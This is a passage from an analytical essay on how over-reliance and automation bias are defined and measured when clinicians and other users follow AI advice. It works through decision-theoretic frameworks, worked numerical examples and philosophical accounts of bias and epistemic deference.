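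Percentages also depend on the denominator. The reader in the invented example made 160 over-reliance errors. That is 53 per cent of the cases where she was right and the tool was wrong, but 16 per cent of all the cases where they disagreed, which is the denominator that Raees and Papangelis give. If she and the tool had also agreed on another 3,000 scans, it would be 4 per cent of the total, the kind of figure that Rosbach and colleagues report. All three figures are valid, but someone who compares 53 per cent in one paper with 4 per cent in another may mistake a difference in denominators for a difference between hospitals.

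This literature may also not apply to medicine, because 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers, who had less at stake than a doctor and often no expertise in the task.

### Judging with hindsight

The main objection to this view is that clinicians cannot apply its standard when they make a decision. Telling them to follow the tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong does not help, because they do not yet know which it is. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls reliance of this kind "outcome-graded" and points out that researchers can measure it only afterwards.

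*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes appropriate reliance as relying on an AI system when it is more accurate than humans and, ideally, not relying on it whenever it is wrong. The second half of this definition can require hindsight. Suppose a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, and she has no way to tell which of the tool's answers are wrong. She cannot both follow the tool every time, as the first half requires, and reject it one time in ten, as the second half requires. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise argues that the current definition can lead to contradictions.

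Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this objection. If a tool's errors are random and nobody can detect them, they write, people who want the best performance should always follow the tool if it does better than they do on average, and never if it does worse. They intend their ratios for tools with systematic errors, which people might learn to recognise. This concession means that accepting wrong advice is a sign of poor judgement only if something about the case could have alerted the person to the error.

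A defender of this view can reply that outcomes can be measured without blaming anyone. A hospital choosing between two tools wants to know how many correct diagnoses its doctors will give up with each, whoever is at fault. Luck also matters less over many cases. If one radiologist keeps 47 per cent of her correct answers when the tool gives wrong advice, and a colleague with the same tool and similar scans keeps 70 per cent while accepting just as much good advice, the first probably has something to learn from the second. This reply works for comparing tools and groups of decisions, but it does not justify calling a single decision over-reliance just because the advice was wrong.

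Following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice is not enough for a good result. *In Search of Verifiability* describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI's help. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is correct and follow it only then, so their reliance is nearly perfect. Yet Avery's strategy gives an expected accuracy of 82 per cent and Blake's only 55 per cent. The difference must come from the images where they reject the AI's answer and have to find another. Similarly, a doctor who correctly rejects a suggested diagnosis still has many others to consider.

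### Agreement and other benefits

Both ratios leave out cases in which the person and the tool agree at the start. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain that reliance cannot be inferred from these cases, because the person may be acting on her own judgement. This is a reasonable measurement rule, but it excludes some important errors. A doctor inclined to call a nodule benign might have looked again if the tool had not agreed with her. If the nodule is cancerous, neither ratio includes the missed diagnosis.

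Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice may also make them more careful than they normally are. Researchers use this technique to reduce over-reliance, as He and colleagues describe. Many clinical tools instead display their output straight away, so clinicians never commit to an answer first. Such experiments therefore probably underestimate how often clinicians accept wrong advice in ordinary work.

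One solution is to compare people's accuracy with and without the tool, an approach that Ibrahim and colleagues call outcome-oriented. The comparison includes every case, whether or not the person and the tool agreed. It can show whether a tool helps or harms overall, but not which decisions the tool changed.

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that measures of reliance miss much of what clinicians use software for. Most experiments ask a clinician to accept or reject one recommendation, but in practice she may follow part of it, or take an idea from it and do something else. Doctors might also pay attention to a recommendation in a study but have no use for it on a ward, where it appears after they have placed the order. And they may value a tool for reasons unrelated to the decision, such as using its explanations to talk to patients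 or to justify a treatment to colleagues.

They also argue that wrong advice can have good effects. Suppose a tool wrongly suggests a serious disease and a doctor, half persuaded, orders a test or an early follow-up. An experiment that records only her diagnosis would count this as an over-reliance error, even though the test might correct the mistake or reveal something else. This is a fair criticism of experiments that stop at the diagnosis, but it doesn't apply to the four radiologists' patients, because a label of "benign" tends to end the investigation. Unnecessary tests can also do harm, so a researcher would have to follow the patients to find out whether the advice had helped.

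Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic experiments. For example, radiologists could write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient. They also recommend measuring the clinician's wider goals. This approach still judges by outcomes, but by ones that matter more than agreement with the tool.

### The four radiologists

If over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, all four radiologists over-relied to the same degree. Each reported a suspicious nodule as benign because the software had classified it that way. If the nodule had been harmless, none of them would have over-relied, including the one who never opened the images.

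The narrower measure requires a correct first answer, so it leaves out the radiologist who did not read the scan, even though she took the least care of the four. An experimenter who made her write down an answer before showing her the label would have forced her to look at the scan, which would have changed the case.

The narrower measure counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whether the radiologist came to believe the tool or only wanted to avoid writing a justification.

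The doubtful case also counts as over-reliance under this definition, and this is the hardest classification to accept. The radiologist was unsure and followed a tool that she knew was right more often than she was. If she does the same whenever she is unsure and the tool disagrees with her, and the tool is still right more often than she is in those cases, most of her switches will count as correct AI reliance. She would make the same decision for the same reasons each time, and only the biopsy results would differ.

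## The view that reliance should match what a rational user would do

One can judge a radiologist by her rule for using the software over many scans, instead of by the outcome of a single scan. On this view, she relies on it appropriately if she follows it when a rational user with the same information would, and over-relies if she follows it more often than that user would.

*In Search of Verifiability* calls this standard "strategy-graded" and argues for it with two identical loan applications. An AI predicts that both applicants will repay, but one defaults. By the outcome standard, a bank officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and over-relied once, although she had no way to tell the applications apart.

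### Calibrated trust

The view comes from the older idea that people should trust a machine as much as its performance warrants. Lee and See call this match calibration. They also ask for resolution, meaning that a person's trust should vary as much as the system's capability does. A doctor's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time barely more than one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Trust should also keep up with changes in the system.

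Lee and See tentatively suggest that generally trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. They cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of an automated system's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent.

Whether to follow advice depends on the user's own accuracy as well as the tool's, so calibrated trust in the tool does not settle it. A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time deserves the same trust from everyone. But if it disagrees with a doctor on a yes-or-no question, and she knows nothing else about the case, she should keep her answer if she is right 90 per cent of the time and switch to the tool's if she is right only 60 per cent.

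Often she does know something else, and *In Search of Verifiability* lists several kinds of information that her expectations could rest on. If she knows only which of them, she or the tool, has done better in the past, she can only follow that one, and the pair will never do better than its better member. If she can recognise the cases in which the tool tends to fail, she can improve on this by overriding it in those cases, as experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. She may also know that the tool's errors are mostly of one kind. If it rarely raises a false alarm, she can accept its alarms and concentrate on checking the scans it passes as clear.

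### How often to follow, and when

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman, states this view mathematically. It starts from two findings that seem to contradict each other. In many experiments, people helped by an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have scored higher by always following the AI, which suggests that they under-relied on it. But when researchers sorted the errors in some of these experiments, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which the researchers called over-reliance.

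Guo's group argues that the usual definition mixes up how often people follow the AI with whether they follow it in the right cases. To separate these, the framework defines the reliance level as

*γ* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer),

which is the probability that the person ends up with the AI's answer when the two differ. The appropriate reliance level is that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right in cases of that kind, and picks the one with the higher expected score. A person over-relies if her level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower.

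Suppose the reader who disagreed with her tool on 1,000 scans had low confidence in her own answer on 800 of them, and the tool was right on 640 of those. She had high confidence on the other 200, where the tool was right on 60 and she was right on 140. She followed the tool when she was unsure and kept her answer when she was sure, so she got 640 + 140 = 780 scans right. If her confidence is the only thing that distinguishes the scans, no other rule does better. The ideal decision-maker would also follow the tool in 80 per cent of the disagreements and make the same 160 "over-reliance errors", so by this standard the reader did not over-rely at all.

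The framework places scores on a scale set by a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the score that the better of the person and the tool would get alone. Always following the tool gives 700 correct answers and never following it gives 300, so the baseline is 700. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, 780. The difference of 80 is the value of combining the person and the tool, and no user could gain more than that.

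People fall short of the benchmark by following the AI at the wrong rate, which causes reliance loss, or by following it in the wrong cases, which causes discrimination loss. To tell these apart, the framework asks what an ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. Call this score *M*, the benchmark *R*, the baseline *R*₀ and the person's actual score *B*. Then

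reliance loss = (*R* − *M*) / (*R* − *R*₀), and

discrimination loss = (*M* − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

| How the reader uses the tool | Times followed | Correct (*B*) | Best possible at that rate (*M*) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it only when unsure | 800 | 780 | 780 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 1 | 0 |
| Never follows it | 0 | 300 | 300 | 6 | 0 |
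| Follows it in 800 cases at random | 800 | 620 | 780 | 0 | 2 |
| Follows it 550 times when it is right and 200 times when it is wrong | 750 | 650 | 750 | 0.375 | 1.25 |

A reader who always follows the tool has a reliance loss of (780 − 700) / 80 = 1, so she loses all the value of combining her judgement with the tool's. A reader who follows the tool in 800 cases chosen at random will, on average, be right in 560 of those and in 60 of the 200 where she keeps her own answer, for a total of 620. Her reliance level is perfect, but her discrimination loss is (780 − 620) / 80 = 2, and she would have been right more often if she had always followed the tool.

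The last row shows the same contradiction. This reader scores 650, which is worse than the tool alone, and 200 of her 350 errors come from accepting wrong advice. She follows the tool slightly less often than she should, although a count of her errors would suggest that she over-relies. If she became more sceptical of all its advice, she would probably score even lower. Most of her loss comes from following the tool in the wrong cases.

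### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo's group applied the framework to three published experiments, none of them medical. In one, from 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with varying amounts of help from an AI. People performed better, and accepted the AI's answers more often, when it gave them more information. Guo's group found that participants in every condition would have done better by always following the AI. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the participants' own answers, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing people and AI together outperforming either alone.

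In that experiment, people who saw the AI's overall accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap explanation, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is odd, because no one can work out which answers are wrong from a single accuracy figure for all the reviews. The scale also works badly when the AI is so much better than the people, because both losses are fractions of the value of combining the two. They look enormous when that value is small and are undefined when it is zero.

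Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by using an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from the American law-school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Their performance suffered far more because they chose poorly which of its answers to accept. Training them to trust the AI less, the obvious remedy for over-reliance, would therefore have done almost nothing to improve their results.

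In the third experiment, also from 2021, Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton had people predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others had to make their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. According to the reanalysis, people who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the software's might therefore bring their reliance closer to the right level without helping them spot its errors.

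All these results depend on the benchmark, which is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike. If a hotel review appears only once in the data, an ideal decision-maker who knows everything in the data also knows whether that review was genuine. Comparing people with her then means judging them with hindsight, which this view was supposed to avoid. Guo's group recognises that this estimate is too high and calculates a lower one by grouping similar cases. The main results use the high estimate, although the group says the low one supports the same conclusions. The high estimate can make people's discrimination look worse than it was, because it counts the ideal decision-maker as spotting errors that nobody could have spotted.

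A newer experiment also found that people can follow an AI more without getting better at telling when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed each car from its photographs and its specifications. Some saw only the AI's overall answer, and others also saw its conclusion from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, people who could see this followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing this made no difference.

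The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not it agreed with the participant, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. But agreement between two sources usually is evidence, and a participant who didn't know how the researchers had chosen the cars had good reason to find it reassuring. Her response may have been rational given what she knew, even though it would have been irrational for someone who knew the true error rates.

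### What the ideal user knows

The framework's ideal user knows the true error rates, including how they depend on how common a disease is. Real people often ignore this dependence, as the designers of oversensitive alarms do, a mistake called base-rate neglect. If 1 per cent of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women, a woman who tests positive has only about a 7 per cent chance of having cancer. Even physicians often give a much higher figure, such as the 80 per cent detection rate.

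In a 2025 experiment, von Felten and colleagues studied the effects of a similar fault by building two versions of a tool that distinguished colds, influenza and dengue fever. They trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data with a class imbalance, in which about 90 per cent of the cases were dengue. Forty-six lay participants read that colds were extremely common and dengue very rare in Europe. They then diagnosed 60 fictional patients with each tool, answering before and after seeing its advice. The researchers selected the patients so that each tool diagnosed half of them correctly.

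Participants who had been wrong switched to correct advice 55 per cent of the time on average with the balanced tool, but only 12 per cent of the time with the unbalanced one. However, participants using the unbalanced tool kept more of their own correct answers, 75 per cent compared with 58. Many had probably noticed that something was wrong with the tool and stopped following its advice. A user who understood the fault would have given less weight to its dengue diagnoses and more to its rare diagnoses of colds and influenza.

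Participants still gave the unbalanced tool some weight. Its advice raised the odds that they chose dengue over a cold by more than half, whereas the balanced tool's advice lowered those odds by about a fifth. As the trials went on, participants using the unbalanced tool also chose dengue more often before seeing any advice, although this analysis was exploratory.

Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the tool's bias and the participants' base-rate neglect reinforced each other. But the participants may not have been irrational. The patients in the balanced condition were evenly divided among the three diseases, so anyone who applied the stated base rates would have diagnosed dengue far too rarely. A rational participant would have needed to know whether to use the base rates in the instructions or those in the experiment.

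An ideal user also needs to know how much the tool's errors overlap with her own. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a tool each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient, a flag means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if the tool and the doctor respond to exactly the same features of the same image, the tool's flag adds no information and the chance remains 6.5 per cent.

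Amin and colleagues use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping evidence as independent. An ideal user allows for the overlap, so having a tool never makes her decisions worse. In their mathematical model, a user with correlation neglect can do worse with an informative tool than with none, especially if the tool is weak and draws partly on evidence she already has. When the overlap is high in this model, the best arrangement is always for either the person or the tool to decide alone. The reliance level, like the two reliance ratios, does not capture any harm that correlation neglect does when the doctor and the tool agree.

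Guo's group has since moved away from treating the decision as a choice between two answers. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much a further piece of information could add to the best use of the information already contained in people's decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, applied this approach to detecting deepfake videos. The AI's predictions provided about 65 per cent of the total possible value, people's unaided judgements about 15 per cent, and their AI-assisted judgements only about 30 per cent. People therefore left much of the useful information in the AI's predictions unused.

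The same paper compares five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, judging both against two blood tests. Each model contained useful information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. The radiologists were not trying to predict blood test results, so the comparison is a poor measure of their skill, but it suggests that a doctor who simply chooses between the model's answer and their own loses useful information.

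How much a tool helps also depends on whether it uses information that its user lacks. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices with one of two equally accurate AI models. One model used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so participants couldn't interpret them, while the other used only facts that participants understood. The model with the disguised facts reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. When the explanation highlighted where the model had information that people tended to miss, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. The researchers had built this difference in information into the task, so hospitals should not expect the same figures, but they could reasonably ask what a tool adds to their doctors' knowledge as well as how accurate it is.

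### Can a clinician use this standard?

A hospital can't calculate a reliance level from one missed cancer, because a single decision is little evidence of the policy behind it. The hospital could ask the radiologist how confident she was, but the framework uses only the answers people gave, not their reasons. A radiologist who follows the tool whenever she is tired might, by coincidence, match the ideal pattern as well as one who carefully weighs her own confidence.

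Clinicians also rarely know the error rates they need. Suppose the reader and her tool agreed on another 3,000 scans and were both right on 2,900 of them. The tool is then right on 3,600 of the 4,000 scans, or 90 per cent, and she is right on 80 per cent. A vendor might advertise the 90 per cent, but she needs to know that the tool is right only 30 per cent of the time when she is sure and it disagrees with her. To find this out, her hospital would have to record her answer and confidence before she saw the tool's answer, and later learn the true diagnosis.

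This figure can completely change her best policy. If the tool were right on 120 of the 200 scans where she was sure, instead of 60, she should follow it every time. To be reasonably confident that the rate was 40 per cent rather than 50, she would need about 200 such disagreements, which in this example would take 4,000 scans, and the vendor might update the software before then.

Guo and colleagues reply that their method doesn't require real people to be perfectly rational. The ideal user is a benchmark that shows how much room there is for improvement. This is a good defence of using the method to compare tools or training programmes. But a doctor who has made no mistake can still fall short of an ideal user who knows all the error rates. To accuse her of over-relying, one has to compare her with someone who knows only what she could reasonably have found out.

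The framework also leaves out the effort of forming an opinion. In the example, the reader must study all 4,000 scans to get 80 more correct answers than the tool would alone. That is one extra correct answer for every 50 scans, which takes her more than four hours at five minutes a scan. Most people would think this worthwhile if the answer were a cancer diagnosis, but it leaves her less time for other work. A full account of rational use would include this time, as the calculation of when to check a tool does.

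The best policy also depends on how decisions are scored. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies measured the accuracy of final decisions, which usually means that every correct answer counts equally. In medicine, a missed cancer is normally much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. If it is 20 times as bad, a follow-up is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above one in 21, or about 5 per cent. When the reader is unsure and the tool disagrees with her, the tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If that rate also holds for its "benign" labels, she should order a follow-up even though the tool is probably right. The framework can account for this because it works with any score, but a researcher who uses plain accuracy will get the wrong policy.

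### The four radiologists

This view most favors the radiologist in the doubtful case. She knows the tool is right more often than she is on nodules of this kind, so she gives the most correct labels by following it, and the unlucky result does not make her decision over-reliance. This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If the remaining chance of cancer was high enough to justify a follow-up, she was right to think the tool's label was more likely to be correct but wrong to send the patient home because of it.

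When the radiologist is confident in her own answer, the invented figures give the tool a 30 per cent chance of being right. A rational user would keep her own answer, so the radiologist over-relies by following the tool. This counts as over-reliance because of the error rates, not because she saw the warning signs. If the tool were usually right even when she was sure, a rational user would follow it despite the spiky margin and the growth.

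The radiologist who never opened the images has no answer of her own, so strictly speaking she has no reliance level. In effect she always follows the tool, which loses the 80 extra correct answers she could have contributed. She is at fault unless the time she saved did more good elsewhere, which is unlikely if she could have caught cancers the tool missed.

The verdict on the radiologist in the pressured case depends on whose interests the score includes. A rational user who cared only about this patient would have overridden the tool. One who also considered the time needed to write the justification and the patients still waiting might accept the tool's label on a harmless finding, but would be unlikely to accept it on a possible cancer. If the pressured radiologist was as sure as the radiologist in the confident case, the framework would record the same loss for both, although only the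 confident one would benefit from learning more about when the tool is wrong.

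## The distinction between weak and strong automation bias

The confident radiologist and the pressured one may give the same answers and have the same error rate. But the pressured one follows the software despite disbelieving it, while the confident one lets its label outweigh her own judgement.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), Perica Jovchevski, Stefan Buijsman and Mark Neerincx of Delft University of Technology classify cases of automation bias by how the person treats evidence against the software's advice. In weak automation bias, the person never consults that evidence. In strong automation bias, which the paper mainly addresses, the person is aware of the evidence but follows the advice anyway.

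### Two theories of bias

The distinction draws on a disagreement among philosophers about what a bias is. On the functional theory, a bias is a mechanism for handling uncertainty. Johnson (2024) gives an example from vision in *Varieties of Bias*. A shaded circle on a page could be a bump lit from above, a hollow lit from below or a flat drawing. The light reaching the eye fits all three, but people see a bump because their visual system processes the image as if light came from above. Such biases are often useful, and nobody could learn much from limited evidence without some of them.

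In a 2022 book, Thomas Kelly defends the norm-theoretic account, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as the norm that beliefs should fit the evidence. In people, such a departure is a fault. *Bias*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses the example of a biased coin, which departs systematically from the standard set by a fair one. Because the departure must be systematic, a single mistaken act of deference doesn't show that a doctor is biased, just as a single toss that lands heads doesn't show that a coin is.

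Jovchevski and colleagues see roughly the same division in research on automation bias. Some researchers attribute the bias to a mental shortcut and others to overtrust, which can come from a system's reputation or from good experiences with it. In a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human aid. Participants also trusted the automated aid more after reading an explanation of why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

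Both explanations may be right in different circumstances. Skitka's group found that people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to obey wrong directives when the contrary information was in plain view. These beliefs made less difference when the information took more effort to find. This fits the idea that people fail to look because they are lazy or distracted, while some who do look still follow the machine because they trust it.

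### Evidence within reach

Both forms of automation bias require evidence that contradicts the advice. A pilot who follows an automated navigation instruction when the flight instruments visibly contradict it shows automation bias. Following the instruction when the pilot has no contradicting evidence available may be the same error, but it isn't automation bias.

The evidence must also be accessible. For Jovchevski and colleagues, this means that someone with the expertise the person's job demands could recognise the information as contradictory if she thought about it as well as she could. The person need not have noticed it, but being able to open it on her computer is not enough. A nodule's spiky margin is accessible to a radiologist, but not to a patient looking at the same image. Information that is unreasonably burdensome to obtain does not count, even if it is technically available.

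Errors caused by impossible workloads therefore don't count as automation bias. If a hospital gives a radiologist ten seconds per scan, she has no realistic chance of recognising the warning signs, even if they are on her screen. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this reasoning to Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in the Gaza war to list potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved some targets within seconds, which other writers have called automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts lacked the time to verify the targets or act on what they found, the wrongful killings resulted instead from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

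It seems right not to blame an operator for failing to do the impossible. But workload is a matter of degree, and few people think their best at the end of a shift, so many hospital cases will be hard to classify.

Because weak automation bias requires contrary evidence, it also, oddly, separates cases that are equally careless. If a radiologist signs two reports without opening the images, and only one of the scans contains warning signs, she shows weak automation bias only in that case. On the view that the fault lies in not checking, the two reports would count the same.

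Advice can be correct even when there is evidence against it. For example, a harmless nodule can also have a spiky margin. Taken literally, the definition of strong automation bias therefore covers some people who follow correct advice. In practice, Jovchevski and colleagues look for the bias in errors, as most researchers do.

### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence when the stakes are high. A negligent clinician doesn't intend harm, but exposes the patient to a risk she could have avoided by taking the care her job requires. Their example is the experiment in which medical students checked fewer drugs when they had prescribing software.

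Someone who has noticed the contrary evidence, or has weighed it and reached her own conclusion, is not negligent in this way. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if she still gives the system's output more weight, she is showing epistemic deference, treating the output as more credible than her own judgement simply because it comes from the system. They regard the pathologists who gave up correct estimates for the tool's wrong ones as a close match. This assumes that the pathologists discounted the evidence rather than failing to take it in, and Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on which happens.

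They think deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task, particularly if people can't verify its answers or would need an unreasonably long time to do so. Human intervention might then be undesirable. They object to deference when a person has examined contrary evidence and has concluded, or could conclude, from it that the output is incorrect. In their view, such deference compromises her autonomy and her duty to exercise judgement.

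Much medical evidence falls between these two situations. A spiky margin makes cancer more likely, and a "benign" label from an accurate tool makes it less likely. A radiologist who considers both and decides that the tool is probably right has followed it despite contrary evidence, but she may have weighed that evidence correctly.

### The sceptic's objection

An anonymous reviewer of the paper raised an objection along these lines. The pathologists who changed their estimates may have been unsure of them and may have found the tool reliable before. If so, it was rational to follow the tool, and rational deference is not a bias. Strong automation bias would then occur only when a person is confident that the system is wrong but follows it anyway. The reviewer doubted that this happens, and therefore that strong automation bias exists, at least without an experiment that controls for confidence.

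A study of ear disease shows that deferring to a good system can be sensible. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians ranging from junior residents to professors diagnosed images before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The AI disagreed with their first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The clinicians accepted its recommendation in 395 of these cases, and their final diagnosis was correct in 379 of them. When they rejected it, they were right in only 33 of 104 cases. They switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's incorrect one at most 13 times.

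### Does confidence matter to calibration?

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the objection misunderstands overtrust. A person's confidence in her own judgement may affect how much she trusts the system, but it has no bearing on whether that trust matches the system's abilities. Someone unsure of herself can therefore overtrust the system as easily as someone confident.

This is correct, but it shows only that unsure people can overtrust a system. The sceptic could accept that and still deny that the pathologists overtrusted the system.

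Jovchevski and colleagues rely on results to show that pathologists overtrusted the tool. They classify a case as overtrust if the pathologist abandoned a correct judgement to follow the tool, but not if following it corrected a mistake. This again raises the problem of hindsight, because the pathologists did not know at the time whether the tool was right.

It would be fair to criticize the pathologists for trusting the tool too much on the images it got wrong if they had some sign that it was less reliable on those images. Their wrong answers alone don't show that they had such a sign.

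The reply also conflicts with its own method. Jovchevski and colleagues say that researchers should isolate other influences on reliance, such as time pressure, before inferring overtrust from results. Lee and See count self-confidence among these influences. To infer overtrust from people's decisions, researchers must therefore control for those people's confidence, as the sceptic asked.

A better test of overtrust would be to ask people how accurate they think a system is and compare their answers with its record. Skitka's students followed an aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, so following an aid does not by itself prove overtrust.

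### The loan officer

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that, even if confidence did matter to calibration, deferring to a system when unsure would not always be rational. They imagine a loan officer assessing a small-business owner whose income varies in an unusual but legitimate way. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy, but rates his confidence at only two out of four. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system was trained on data with too few people with gig-economy incomes, but he defers to it anyway, citing its generally good accuracy in his experience.

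They write that if the officer's decision proves incorrect, it seems justified to call it biased, because he had good reason to trust the system less in this case. The example is persuasive, but the decision doesn't have to prove incorrect to be biased. The officer had the same reason for doubt whether or not the applicant would have repaid, which the bank may never learn if it refuses the loan.

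It is also doubtful that deference was his mistake. His mistake was to ignore what he knew about the system. If he had never heard about the gap in the data, he would have been just as unsure and deferred just as completely, but it would have been hard to criticise him if the system had a better record than he did.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) proposes conditions for deference that fit this diagnosis. A user should defer to a recognised authority unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been shown to work, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. In any of these cases she should withhold or reconsider deference. The loan officer had reason to suspect that his applicant fell outside the system's proper domain,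 so by Lange's conditions he should have stopped to think.

In philosophy, a defeater is a consideration that undermines a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a contrary conclusion, such as a spiky margin when the label is "benign". An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the source, such as a gap in its training data. Jovchevski and colleagues use these terms when discussing warnings that software could display. They define strong automation bias in terms of evidence that contradicts the output, which sounds like a rebutting defeater, but the loan officer example depends mainly on an undercutting one. The example therefore shows little about people who are unsure, have some contrary evidence and have no particular reason to distrust the system.

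Knowing about a gap in the data may not be enough for the officer to decide whether to follow the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is right about 90 per cent of all applicants but only 65 per cent of those with gig-economy incomes. If the officer is unsure about such an applicant and has to choose between the two answers, he should follow the system if he is right 60 per cent of the time in these cases, but not if he is right 70 per cent of the time. He can infer from the gap that the system is probably less accurate here, but not by how much. He might do better to ask for more financial records than to choose immediately.

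The reason he recorded is bad either way, because a good general record is weak evidence about a case that he knows to be unlike most of those behind the record. Lee and See would say that his trust lacked specificity. The example therefore refutes the idea that low confidence is enough to make deference rational. But it relies on the standard of the rational user, which is what a sensible person would conclude from everything the officer knew, including what he knew about the system.

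A pattern of such decisions would be better evidence of bias than a single one. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a person may reasonably think one output mistaken while still regarding the system as more reliable than herself. But if she repeatedly abandons correct judgements for wrong outputs and never adjusts her trust, rational deference becomes a less plausible explanation. Looking for a pattern also fits Kelly's requirement that a bias be systematic.

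### What a confidence rating can show

In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues asked the experts to rate their confidence from one to five after each estimate, and analysed the ratings in their 2026 paper. Experts who had been more confident without the tool later relied on it slightly less. Each extra point of confidence was associated with a fall of 0.03 in reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference between the lowest and highest confidence ratings would be only about 0.12. The result was of borderline statistical significance.

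This is some evidence against the sceptic's suggestion that experts followed the tool mainly because they were unsure. But the analysis combines good and bad advice, and large and small changes of mind, so it does not show how many of the harmful changes came from experts who had been confident. Rosbach and colleagues have released the participants' data, so other researchers could find out. Even then, the experts gave their first ratings at least two weeks before they saw the tool's estimate, and an expert who was sure of an answer at first may not have been sure when she looked at the image again.

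Confidence after seeing the tool's estimate had the opposite relationship with reliance, which rose by 0.08 with each extra point of confidence. Perhaps confident experts were more willing to follow the tool, or perhaps moving towards its estimate made them more confident. In either case, the experts as a group don't seem to have been reporting answers they still believed were wrong. Many may have changed their minds, though this result doesn't show whether they had good reason to.

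Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 trust-game experiment as more direct evidence that people follow AI advice against their own assessment. But the strength of this evidence depends on whether the participants still held that assessment when they acted.

Better confidence ratings would help, but they would not separate all the cases. The loan officer and the radiologist in the doubtful case are both unsure and defer, but he knows of a relevant weakness in his system, while she knows that hers has a good record on nodules like this one. The confident radiologist and the pressured radiologist are both sure, but they follow the tool for different reasons. To separate all these cases, an experiment would have to record what people knew about the system, whether they still believed their first answer at the end, and why they submitted their final answer.

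### The four radiologists

The radiologist in the unread case shows weak automation bias, and on this account was negligent, if the scan contains warning signs she could have recognised in a reasonable time. If it contains no such signs, she may still have been careless, but she had no contrary evidence to neglect.

In the confident case, the radiologist shows strong automation bias if she follows the tool because she considers it more authoritative than herself. Jovchevski and colleagues describe almost the same case. Their radiologist sees a nodule with spiky edges in a patient who has smoked heavily and judges that it is probably not benign, but still discharges the patient because the system classifies the nodule as benign. The sceptic doubts that such people exist.

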